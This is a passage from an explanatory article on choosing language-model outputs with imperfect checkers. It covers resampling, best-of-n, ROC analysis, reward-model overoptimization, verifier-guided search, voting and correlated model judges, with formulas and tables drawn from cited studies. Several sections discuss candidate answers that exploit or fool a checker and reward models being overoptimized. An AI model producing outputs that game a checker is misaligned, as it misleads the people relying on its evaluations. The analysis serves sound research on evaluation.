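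They also built a simple model with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have a base rate of 0.87, while hard tasks make up 42% and have a base rate of 0.13. The checker accepts all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. The table applies the formulas above to these values.

| Attempt | Precision of an acceptance on this attempt | Highest cost of a wrong answer at which submitting pays |
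|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.62 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7, the system should stop after three attempts. It should stop after two if the penalty is 1 and after one if it is 2, and it shouldn't try at all if the penalty is 10. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that the best number of attempts was three or fewer for penalties of 0.7, 1 and 2, and zero for almost every model at a penalty of 10. But precision in this example never falls below 37%, the value for hard tasks, so the system should keep sampling until an answer passes if the penalty is less than about 0.6. Stopping early is right only when the penalty is fairly high, and the researchers had no evidence about how high it is in any real deployment.

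### Limits of the study

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several of the other models in this study date from 2022 or 2023. Current models solve nearly all short Python tasks like these, so the study's ranking of models no longer matters much. The formula still applies to any generator, and developers now resample on harder tasks, where correct answers are again rare.

People wrote the tests used as the checker, but developers often have no human-written tests for a new task and must have a model write them. Model-written tests can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones, and their quality may vary with the model that wrote them. Stroebl and colleagues expected that this could widen the gap between weak and strong models, but they did not test it. They also did not check whether the models had seen the benchmarks' standard tests during training, which could have made wrong programs more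 likely to pass.

The experiments covered only code, and only plain resampling from a fixed prompt, which can't raise the ceiling because it leaves p, t and f unchanged. Revising a program after it has passed, or prompting the model for more varied attempts, might change the candidates enough to raise the ceiling, but the researchers tried neither.

### Stronger models' wrong answers pass more often

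Iyengar returned to these benchmarks in October 2026 and found that the false acceptance rate f rose with the generator's ability, which at first seems to contradict the earlier study. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. The rank correlation between single-sample accuracy and f was 0.97 over 17 models, where 1 would mean identical orderings. On MBPP+, it was 0.95 over ten models. For both benchmarks, he reanalyzed programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. He also ran 80,403 CodeContests programs himself and found the same ordering, though with only three generators.

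Iyengar describes this as a replication, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. As models get stronger, the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls, while the share of wrong programs that the checker accepts rises. The second share probably rises because a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, whereas a weak model's wrong programs often fail the first test.

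Both findings can hold because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Liu and colleagues measured a single-sample accuracy of 10.3% for Vicuna-7B on HumanEval+. If that were its base rate on a single task, an f of 1.5% would give a precision of 88%. The f of 31% is about 21 times higher, so a stronger model would exceed that precision only if its odds of writing a correct program were more than 21 times higher, which requires a base rate above about 70%. GPT-4o-mini reached 83% in the experiment by He and colleagues, which would give a precision of 94%.

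This calculation treats a whole benchmark as one task, but the results change when tasks differ. The next table uses the accuracies Liu and colleagues measured and pools all the programs from each model. The GPT-4 figures come from one program per task.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed the extended tests | Accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 10.9% | 10.3% | 94% |
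| ChatGPT | 69.4% | 62.5% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 86% |

Here the weakest model's accepted programs are the most reliable, because most come from easy tasks. Stroebl and colleagues weighted every task equally, so hard tasks that a weak model rarely passes counted as much as easy ones.

An invented example shows both effects. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the checker accepts every correct program.

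| | Base rate | False acceptance rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, easy tasks | 20% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Weak model, hard tasks | 0.5% | 1% | 33% |
| Strong model, easy tasks | 98% | 20% | 99.6% |
| Strong model, hard tasks | 60% | 40% | 79% |

The strong model's wrong programs are 40 times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but its precision is still higher on both kinds of task because a much larger share of its programs are correct. Averaged over tasks, precision is 66% for the weak model and 89% for the strong one, but pooled over all accepted programs, it is 94% for the weak model and 91% for the strong one.

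The pooled figure describes a system that makes one attempt at each task and submits whatever passes, while the average over tasks describes one that resamples until every task has an accepted answer. A weak model with these tests can therefore be a good choice for a developer who makes one attempt per task and leaves the tasks that fail unanswered. If the developer resamples those tasks until they pass, the share of the weak model's accepted answers that are correct falls from 94% to 66%.

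## Picking the highest-scoring or most common answer

Resampling treats all accepted candidates alike, so the system may submit one that barely passed even when it has another that passed easily. Best-of-n selection instead has the checker score n candidates and submits the highest-scoring one, picking at random if several tie. The developer doesn't need to choose a threshold and knows in advance that each task will require generating and scoring n candidates.

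The system picks a correct answer only if a correct candidate outscores every wrong candidate in the pool. The outcome therefore depends on the upper tails of the score distributions, meaning the few highest scores among correct candidates and among wrong ones.

### One correct answer among many wrong ones

Suppose a checker's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for wrong answers and 3 for correct ones. The difference between one correct and one wrong score then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so the correct answer scores higher with probability Φ(3/√2), or about 98%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

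Now put one correct answer in a pool with n − 1 wrong ones. If the correct answer scores y, it wins when all the others score below y, which has probability Φ(y)^(n−1). Averaging over the possible values of y gives its chance of winning, where φ is the standard normal density:

P(correct answer wins) = ∫ Φ(y)^(n−1) φ(y − 3) dy

| Candidates, one of them correct | Average score of the best wrong answer | Correct answer wins |
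|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 21% |

The checker scores the correct answer higher in 98% of pairs in every row, so a developer who tested it only on pairs would not see the decline. In a pool of 1,000, the best wrong answer scores slightly higher on average than the correct one. If the 999 comparisons were independent, the correct answer would win less than one time in ten million. It actually wins 41% of the time, because every comparison uses the same score for the correct answer, and a score of 5 almost always beats all 999 wrong answers.

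### Success with a fixed base rate

The base rate falls from row to row in that table, because each pool contains only one correct answer however large it is. In practice a generator that keeps sampling also produces more correct candidates. Iyengar gives the exact success rate of best-of-n on a task with base rate p, assuming independent candidates and no ties:

P(n) = n × p × average of H(Y)^(n−1)

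Y is the score of a randomly chosen correct candidate, and H(y) is the share of all candidates that score below y. Any of the n candidates can be the correct winner. For that to happen, the candidate must be correct, which has probability p, and the other n − 1 must score lower.

As n grows, the winning score moves up towards the end of the score range, and the success rate tends to the precision there. The odds formula gives the precision at any particular score y, with densities in place of t and f:

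odds that an answer scoring y is correct = p/(1 − p) × g_c(y)/g_w(y)

Here g_c(y) and g_w(y) are the densities of correct and wrong answers' scores at y. For the two normal distributions above, g_c(y)/g_w(y) is e^(3y − 4.5), which grows without limit. At a base rate of one in 1,000, an answer is correct 8% of the time if it scores 3, 64% if it scores 4, and 97% if it scores 5. The success rate therefore tends to 100%.

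The result is very different if a few wrong answers exploit the checker, meaning they have a feature that wrongly raises their scores. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is such an answer, and that these answers' scores average 6 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation. The table compares the two cases at a base rate of one in 1,000.

| Candidates (n) | Coverage | Success with ordinary wrong answers only | Success when 1 in 10,000 exploits the checker |
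|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 83% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.6% |

Answers that exploit the checker are a tenth as common as correct ones, so a pool of 1,000 candidates usually contains none and the developer sees almost no harm. The success rate peaks below 50%, at a few thousand candidates. At 100,000, the pool contains about ten exploiting answers, and the system nearly always picks one of them.

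In this example, ordinary wrong answers win only because of random scoring error. If the checker scored such a winner again with a new random error, the score would usually fall back towards 0. Averaging several scores would therefore reduce this problem, but an answer that exploits the checker would score around 6 each time.

Random error can also ruin best-of-n if its tails are heavy enough. If wrong answers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, precision would peak at about 5% at a score of 5.4 and fall towards zero at higher scores, even without any exploiting answers. If correct and wrong answers have the same error distribution, and large errors become rarer only as a power of their size, the ratio of the densities tends to 1 as the score rises. Best-of-n with a huge pool is then no better than picking a candidate at random. If large errors become rarer exponentially,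 the ratio tends to a constant. With an error scale of 1 and means still 3 apart, that constant is about 20, which would give a success rate of 2%.

Many judges give whole-number scores, say from 0 to 10, so answers in large pools tie for the top score. Iyengar shows that as the pool grows, the success rate approaches the precision of the highest score the judge actually gives. If 1% of all answers are correct, and the judge gives the top score to 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, only 11% of the answers with the top score are correct. A larger pool cannot raise the success rate above that, and best-of-n has the same ceiling as resampling until an answer gets the top score.

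Ranking candidates by score helps when the checker's high scores are more reliable than its merely acceptable ones. In the example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of about 1.7 accepts 90% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. At a base rate of one correct answer in 1,000, only 2% of accepted answers are correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates with the same checker gives a correct answer 83% of the time.

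### The ROC curve and best-of-n

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots t against f for every threshold, matters for best-of-n as well as for resampling. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, which is 98% in the normal example.

*ROC-n-reroll* proves that this curve and the base rate together determine the accuracy of best-of-n on a task. Writing t(f) for the highest t available at a given f, the accuracy for n of at least 2 is

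P(n) = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫ [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f))]^(n−1) df

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The bracket is the probability that a candidate scores below the threshold whose false acceptance rate is f. The term after the minus sign is therefore the probability that a wrong candidate comes top. With a perfect checker, t(f) is always 1 and the formula reduces to coverage.

For two candidates, the formula becomes p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the curve. A is also the checker's accuracy at scoring a correct candidate above a wrong one, and it is all a developer needs to know about the checker in this case. As n grows, only the part of the curve near f = 0 matters, because that part describes the highest scores. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, accuracy tends to mp/(mp + 1 − p). If the strictest threshold accepts some correct candidates and no wrong ones, accuracy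 tends to 1.

As its threshold gets stricter, resampling approaches the same limit. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as f rises, resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of candidates. In the paper's experiments on MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, resampling was more accurate at small budgets, but the gap disappeared at larger ones. Best-of-n has the practical advantages of being easier to run in parallel and using a fixed number of candidates.

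If the curve is concave, best-of-n accuracy also never falls as n grows. The curve is not concave when answers in some higher range of scores are less likely to be correct than answers in a lower range, as in the example with exploiting answers. If accuracy on a task with right and wrong answers really falls with more candidates, the checker must be misranking answers in this way.

Small trials cannot rule out an eventual fall in accuracy. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that for any checker whose accuracy tends to a limit below 1, other checkers could give nearly the same results up to any chosen number of candidates, after which their accuracy could tend to 0 or to 1. A concave curve rules out an eventual fall, but a developer still can't tell from it whether accuracy will level off or approach 1. In the experiments, language models scored each answer from 0 to 10 after writing out their reasoning,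 and the researchers averaged five scores for a finer scale. On one GSM8K problem, different checkers gave almost identical results up to three candidates and then diverged. On the whole dataset, Qwen models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well as checkers at low budgets, but a gap appeared at higher ones.

Testing a checker on candidates from many tasks at once can also make it look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, Iyengar measured an area under the curve of 0.79 with all tasks pooled but only 0.75 within tasks. The checker gave higher scores to all candidates for easy tasks, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help best-of-n, since best-of-n chooses among candidates for the same task.

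### Reward models and too much selection

Accuracy fell with more candidates in one of the early experiments on best-of-n for mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained a checker for it. They fine-tuned a generator from the GPT-3 family, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model to predict these labels, and at test time submitted the solution it rated most likely to be correct. With enough training data, the method improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

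With a checker of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger pools were more likely to contain solutions that fooled the checker. If the fall was more than noise, *ROC-n-reroll*'s theorem supports this explanation, since random error with a concave ROC curve could not have caused the fall. Two details of the training also fit the explanation. The labels counted a solution as correct if it reached the right answer, even by faulty reasoning. A small checker with a large generator also worked better than a large checker with a small generator, which the researchers took as a sign that the checker might rely on coarse features of a solution. They also let several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer, which makes the result depend less on a single very high score.

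In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem with graded quality instead of right and wrong answers. Because human ratings are expensive and noisy, the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained other reward models to imitate it and used these to select answers, through either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of submitted answers has moved from the generator's original distribution. For best-of-n without ties, this divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

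The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence and then declined. Reward models of different sizes followed smooth curves, so the researchers could predict the gold score for a given size. Larger generators started from better answers and gained less from selection, but the gap between the imitation's score and the gold score was very similar across generator sizes.

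These curves don't say how much selection a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns only from comparisons between pairs of answers. Its expected gain in true quality over the unselected generator is at most

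σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + r)))

K is the KL divergence, and r is the expected number of answers in the comparison data that are also possible answers to the new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the system can at most pick the best of these r answers. The limit is 3.9σ for 2,000 such answers and 5.4σ for 2 million, so a thousandfold increase in data raises it by less than 40%. For best-of-n, the limit stops rising once n is about three times r.

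The model assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so it doesn't account for a reward model generalizing from one answer to a similar one, as real reward models do. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Gains grew with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. Because the gold standard was again a model, the experiment shows how well small reward models imitate a large one, but not how well either reflects human preferences.

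### When the checker guides the search

Best-of-n cannot lower coverage, because the checker scores only finished candidates. Some systems use the checker earlier, to decide which partial solutions the generator should continue. In beam search, the generator writes several possible next steps, the checker scores the partial solutions, and the system keeps only the highest-scoring few. If it discards every partial solution that could have led to a correct answer, the final pool contains no correct candidate.

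In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They trained two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of checker. One estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in a correct answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. They measured coverage, so neither method had to choose among its finished solutions.

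With one finished solution per problem, search with the step-by-step checker beat plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. It had lost this lead by 16 solutions and was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, search with the other checker fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points lower at 32. The setup favoured search, because the generator wrote eight possible continuations for every partial solution kept.

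Search did worst on hard problems, where developers most want it. With DeepSeekMath and the checker that estimated the chance of success, search's coverage at 32 solutions was 3 points below plain sampling's on the easiest MATH problems and 24 points below on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap on that level grew to 33 points.

Yu and colleagues then looked for the step where each failed search had gone wrong. They had the generator complete partial solutions several times and counted a partial solution as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the generator had produced viable partial solutions, but the checker had ranked them too low to be kept. When the researchers increased the number of candidates for the first step, more problems had a viable one, but the checker became barely better at keeping one, and sometimes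 worse. A completion can reach the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, so the test may count flawed partial solutions as viable, and the generator may have caused some of these failures.

Small errors can add up over a long solution. If the checker has an independent 95% chance of keeping the only viable path at each step, that path has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) found that seemingly harmless errors could grow into catastrophic failures with standard generation methods. It studies limiting the damage through backtracking, which lets the system return to an earlier point.

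### Voting

Majority voting works like best-of-n with the number of matching candidates as the score. A correct answer with a base rate of 10% can win if no wrong answer makes up more than 1% of the candidates. But if one wrong answer makes up 20%, voting picks the correct answer only about 3% of the time with 100 candidates and almost never with 1,000, although the pool is nearly certain to contain it. Adding candidates makes the vote more certain to return the generator's most common answer. A correct answer with a base rate of one in 1,000 wins large votes only if no wrong answer is more common than that.

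Across a set of tasks, the success rate of voting therefore levels off at the share of tasks where the correct answer is the most common one. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and chose final answers by voting or with reward models. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the success rate of the most improved selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

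With 10,000 answers per problem, at least one was correct for 126 of the 128 problems, but that method chose a correct answer for only 53. The last 9,900 answers included correct ones for about 20 more problems, and the system solved about one of those. Voting still improved on a single attempt, solving about 43% of problems compared with 27% in Iyengar's analysis of the same samples, but nearly all of that gain came from the first hundred answers.

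*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a checker on the prompts where voting is weakest. The checker is a second model trained to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the final answer. It scores each candidate by how likely the candidate's reasoning is, given its answer. The experiment used a generator with 0.6 billion parameters and 32 candidates per prompt, and included only prompts with both correct and wrong candidates.

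| Prompts | Number of prompts | Random choice | Majority vote | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct answers in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct answers in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

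On Countdown, voting found the correct answer for over a third of the prompts on which most candidates were wrong, presumably because the wrong answers differed from each other. The trained checker was more accurate with about two candidates than voting was with 32. But a Countdown answer is a formula that a short program can check exactly, so this puzzle doesn't need a trained checker. The formula also shows much of the reasoning behind it, which makes the task unusually suitable for a trained checker.

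The GSM8K results are a better guide to tasks without an exact test. The checker was right on about 27 more prompts than voting where correct answers were in the minority, and on about 23 fewer where they were in the majority. Overall, the checker was right on 76.5% of the prompts and voting on 75.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A system can't use the checker on the first group and voting on the second, because sorting prompts into these groups requires knowing the correct answers.

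### A good checker in one subject can fail in another

Iyengar also tested a score from Weaver, a method that combines several weak checkers into one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the candidates, and the system submitted the one with the highest score. With 4 to 64 candidates per problem, it succeeded on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems. Selection using language-model judges' verdicts succeeded on about 81%.

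On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combined score reached only about 43%, while accepting or rejecting candidates with one call to a judge reached 46% to 49%. The combined score had been the better method for mathematics, with the same model writing the candidates. Iyengar did not determine why it did worse on GPQA. He recommends comparing selection methods on a small set of labelled tasks like those the system will face. The comparison should use as many candidates per task as the finished system will, because small pools cannot show what happens at the top of the score range.

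## Asking several judges, or the same judge again

Best-of-n picks the candidate that one checker scores highest, so a wrong answer that exploits a flaw in that checker can win every time. Developers therefore often ask several model judges about each candidate, or ask one judge several times. How much this helps depends on how independent the mistakes in their judgments are.

### What independent checks would achieve

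Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, and one judge's mistake on a candidate makes another's no more likely. If the system requires k judges to accept, it accepts a correct candidate with probability t^k and a wrong one with probability f^k, so

odds that an answer accepted by all k judges is correct = p/(1 − p) × (t/f)^k

Every extra judge multiplies the odds by 18. The table uses a base rate of one in 1,000.

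| Judges who must all accept | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.25% | 24% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.0125% | 85% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.0006% | 99% |

Requiring all three judges to accept a candidate raises precision with little extra work. The generator writes about 1,370 candidates for each correct acceptance, compared with 1,110 for one judge. If each judge sees only the candidates that the earlier judges accepted, three judges need about 5% more calls per candidate than one.

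### A blind spot that all judges share

Now suppose that every judge accepts the same 1% of wrong candidates, perhaps because they contain an error that all the judges would make themselves. Each judge still accepts 5% of wrong candidates overall, so it accepts about 4% of the others, independently of the other judges. A developer who tested the judges one at a time would see the same error rates as before.

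Let b be the share of wrong candidates that fool every judge, and g the rate at which each judge accepts the others. The false acceptance rate of k judges who must all agree is

b + (1 − b)g^k

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but b stays.

| Judges who must all accept | Precision if mistakes are independent | Precision with a 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 6.5% |
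| 3 | 85% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3.4% |

In a pool of 100,000 candidates, three judges accept 73 of the 100 correct ones and about 1,006 of the 99,900 wrong ones. The blind spot accounts for 999 of those wrong candidates. Without the blind spot, only about 12 wrong candidates would pass. Precision can never exceed p/(p + b(1 − p)), which is 9.1% here. Precision falls after the third judge because each further judge rejects a tenth of the remaining correct candidates and almost none of the remaining wrong ones.

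A developer can detect the blind spot by testing two judges on the same wrong candidates. If their mistakes were independent, the second judge would accept 5% of the wrong candidates that the first accepted. In this example it accepts 23%.

### How much real judges' mistakes overlap

The correlation between two judges' errors on wrong candidates in that example is only 0.19. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators served as the truth. Kohli converted the correlation into an effective number of independent judges with a formula from survey statistics:

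effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation predicted about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates.

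Agreement still carried some information, since a unanimous panel was right 91% of the time and a single judge about 68%. But 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences whose human majority label is debatable. Ambiguity can't explain all the overlap in the judges' errors, because the effective number was only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a separate set of response comparisons with fixed correct answers.

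Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined judges from different companies, and the strongest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prompt's wording or the sampling temperature had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

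More recent models are more accurate, but their errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, a second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely above their average. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

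Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap. The correlation between a frontier judge's errors and those of a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's vote was right on 91.5% of the first 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. The effective number describes how much a panel's average error rate varies, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Neither study measured t and f for accepting candidate answers, so their correlations can't be used directly in the formulas above.

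### Unanimity and majority

Panels usually decide by majority vote, which gives lower precision than requiring unanimity. Three independent judges with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 accept 97% of correct candidates by majority and 0.7% of wrong ones. At a base rate of one in 1,000, precision is 12% with a majority vote and 85% with unanimity. Even two judges who must both accept do better than the majority vote, at 24%. A majority vote rejects fewer correct candidates, but that matters little when samples are easy to generate.

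With correlated judges, a majority vote can even lower precision. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability that a call to a judge accepts it. Calls on the same candidate are independent once that probability is fixed. As the number of calls grows, a majority vote accepts every candidate whose probability is above one half and rejects every candidate below it. Write T_k and F_k for the true and false acceptance rates of a majority of k calls. A majority of k calls has a lower precision ceiling than a single call exactly when

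F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, because in the odds formula the ceiling for a given base rate depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If true acceptances rise by a larger factor, the ceiling does not fall even though false acceptances also rise.

Iyengar gives an example with a base rate of 40%. Each call accepts 60% of the wrong candidates with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong candidates, and a vote over very many calls accepts 60%. The table extends his example to nine calls and to unanimity, for two kinds of correct candidate.

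| How calls treat correct candidates | One call | Majority of nine | Majority of very many | All nine accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept 90% of them, never the rest | 56% | 51% | 50% | 93% |
| Accept each one with probability 0.6 | 46% | 46% | 53% | 13% |

In the first row, majority voting doesn't change how often correct candidates are accepted, because their verdicts never vary, but it raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates that pass three calls in four. Unanimity works well there because a wrong candidate rarely passes all nine calls. In the second row, unanimity works very badly because a deceptive wrong candidate passes all nine calls more often than a correct one. A developer therefore needs to know how acceptances are spread over candidates, since the average t and f don't determine which rule is better.

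Majority voting also limits how much a single reliable check can help. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) used seven model judges to score candidate solutions, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of a separate verification. Changing one vote can reverse a majority only when the margin is a single vote, which was the case for just 199 of the panel's 569 errors. The replacement couldn't fix the other 370, however accurate it was. Giving the check a veto would avoid this limit, because the system could then reject an answer that every judge had accepted. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a similar idea for factual claims. When judges accept a claim and the risk that they share an error is high, it checks the claim against evidence instead of asking more judges.

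### Eight judges on mathematics and science

Iyengar tested his condition on the verdicts of the eight judges that accepted about half of all wrong MATH-500 answers, using candidates written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call returned the verdict of one of the eight judges, chosen at random, and he took the majority of one to nine calls. The system then submitted one of the accepted candidates at random.

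| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls relative to one | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine calls relative to one | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which nine calls changed the precision ceiling as shown | Lower on 61% | Higher on 86% |
| Average precision ceiling, one call and nine calls | About 72% for both | 57% and 64% |
| Change in success with 4, 16 and 64 candidates | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points |

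On MATH-500, voting over nine calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. At least six of the eight judges had accepted the same wrong answer in a third of the 11,015 cases. Voting made the system more likely to accept those answers, which cancelled the benefit of rejecting wrong answers that only a few judges had accepted. Voting could raise the acceptance of correct answers only slightly, because a single call already accepted nearly all of them.

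On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, most wrong answers were evidently accepted by fewer than half of the judges, so voting rejected more of them. Wrong answers also varied less in their probability of acceptance. Iyengar's fitted distributions imply a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points on MATH-500 and at most 6 on GPQA. When all wrong answers have about the same chance of passing, and that chance is below one half, a judge's mistake on one call is mostly chance, and further calls correct it. The extra gain with more candidates also makes sense, because a larger pool brings the system closer to its precision ceiling, which the extra calls had raised.

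Average error rates predict the size of such a gain poorly. When Iyengar forecast the GPQA results from t and f pooled over all questions, he got gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, each at least twice the actual gain. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, which the pooled rates didn't reflect. Forecasts that used each question's own candidates and verdicts were within 0.2 points of the actual gains.

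### One judge asked many times

Repeated calls to the same judge help if its mistakes vary from call to call. The best evidence comes from *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to judge solutions to competition mathematics. The model reasons at length before giving a verdict. During training, its accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. Shi and Jin left out training problems that the solver always or never got right, because these could teach the judge to guess from a problem's difficulty instead of looking for mistakes.

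They then collected 64 verdicts on each of 64 solutions per problem. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy to about 97.5% on the 2024 problems and reduced both false acceptances and false rejections. On the 2025 problems, accuracy levelled off at about 96.0%, which is the fairer figure because the researchers had used the 2024 problems to choose the final version of the model. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to biases that more calls can't remove. These biases didn't simply depend on how hard a problem was. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, the judge misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

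To choose an answer, the researchers grouped the solutions by their final answer and gave each group a score:

score = average verdict − 0.1 × ln(NM) / (N_i × M + 1)

N is the number of solutions, N_i the number that reached answer i, and M the number of verdicts on each solution, where a verdict is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The subtracted term penalizes answers with little evidence. With 256 solutions, an answer that appeared once loses 0.28 points after one verdict but only 0.015 after 64. A rare answer that the judge consistently accepts can therefore beat a common one.

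A single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 54.2% of the 2025 problems. Majority voting among solutions levelled off at about 70%. The researchers' rule reached 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 verdicts on each, while coverage was 93.3%. There were only 30 problems, so the last two figures correspond to 25 and 28 problems.

Four problems had a single correct solution among the 256, and the judge found it on one of them. The other three account for the whole gap between the success rate and coverage. They required spatial reasoning, which the judge's underlying model was weak at. On a problem with one correct solution in 256, a judge that accepted 4% of wrong solutions would accept about ten of them. Repeated calls to the judge remove those ten if it accepted them by chance, but not if it lacks the skill to detect the error.

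### Dividing compute between solving and checking

Shi and Jin needed more than 16,000 verdicts per problem to reach 83.3%. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should check solutions or generate more of them and take a majority vote. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve 128 MATH problems. They also trained it on verifications written by GPT-4o and used it to check its own solutions. The system averaged the checker's scores for each solution and submitted the solution with the highest average.

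With 32 checks per solution, this method matched majority voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But a check could be twice as long as a solution, so a solution and its checks could take as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions. When Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for checks, the method needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much for a gain of 3.8%.

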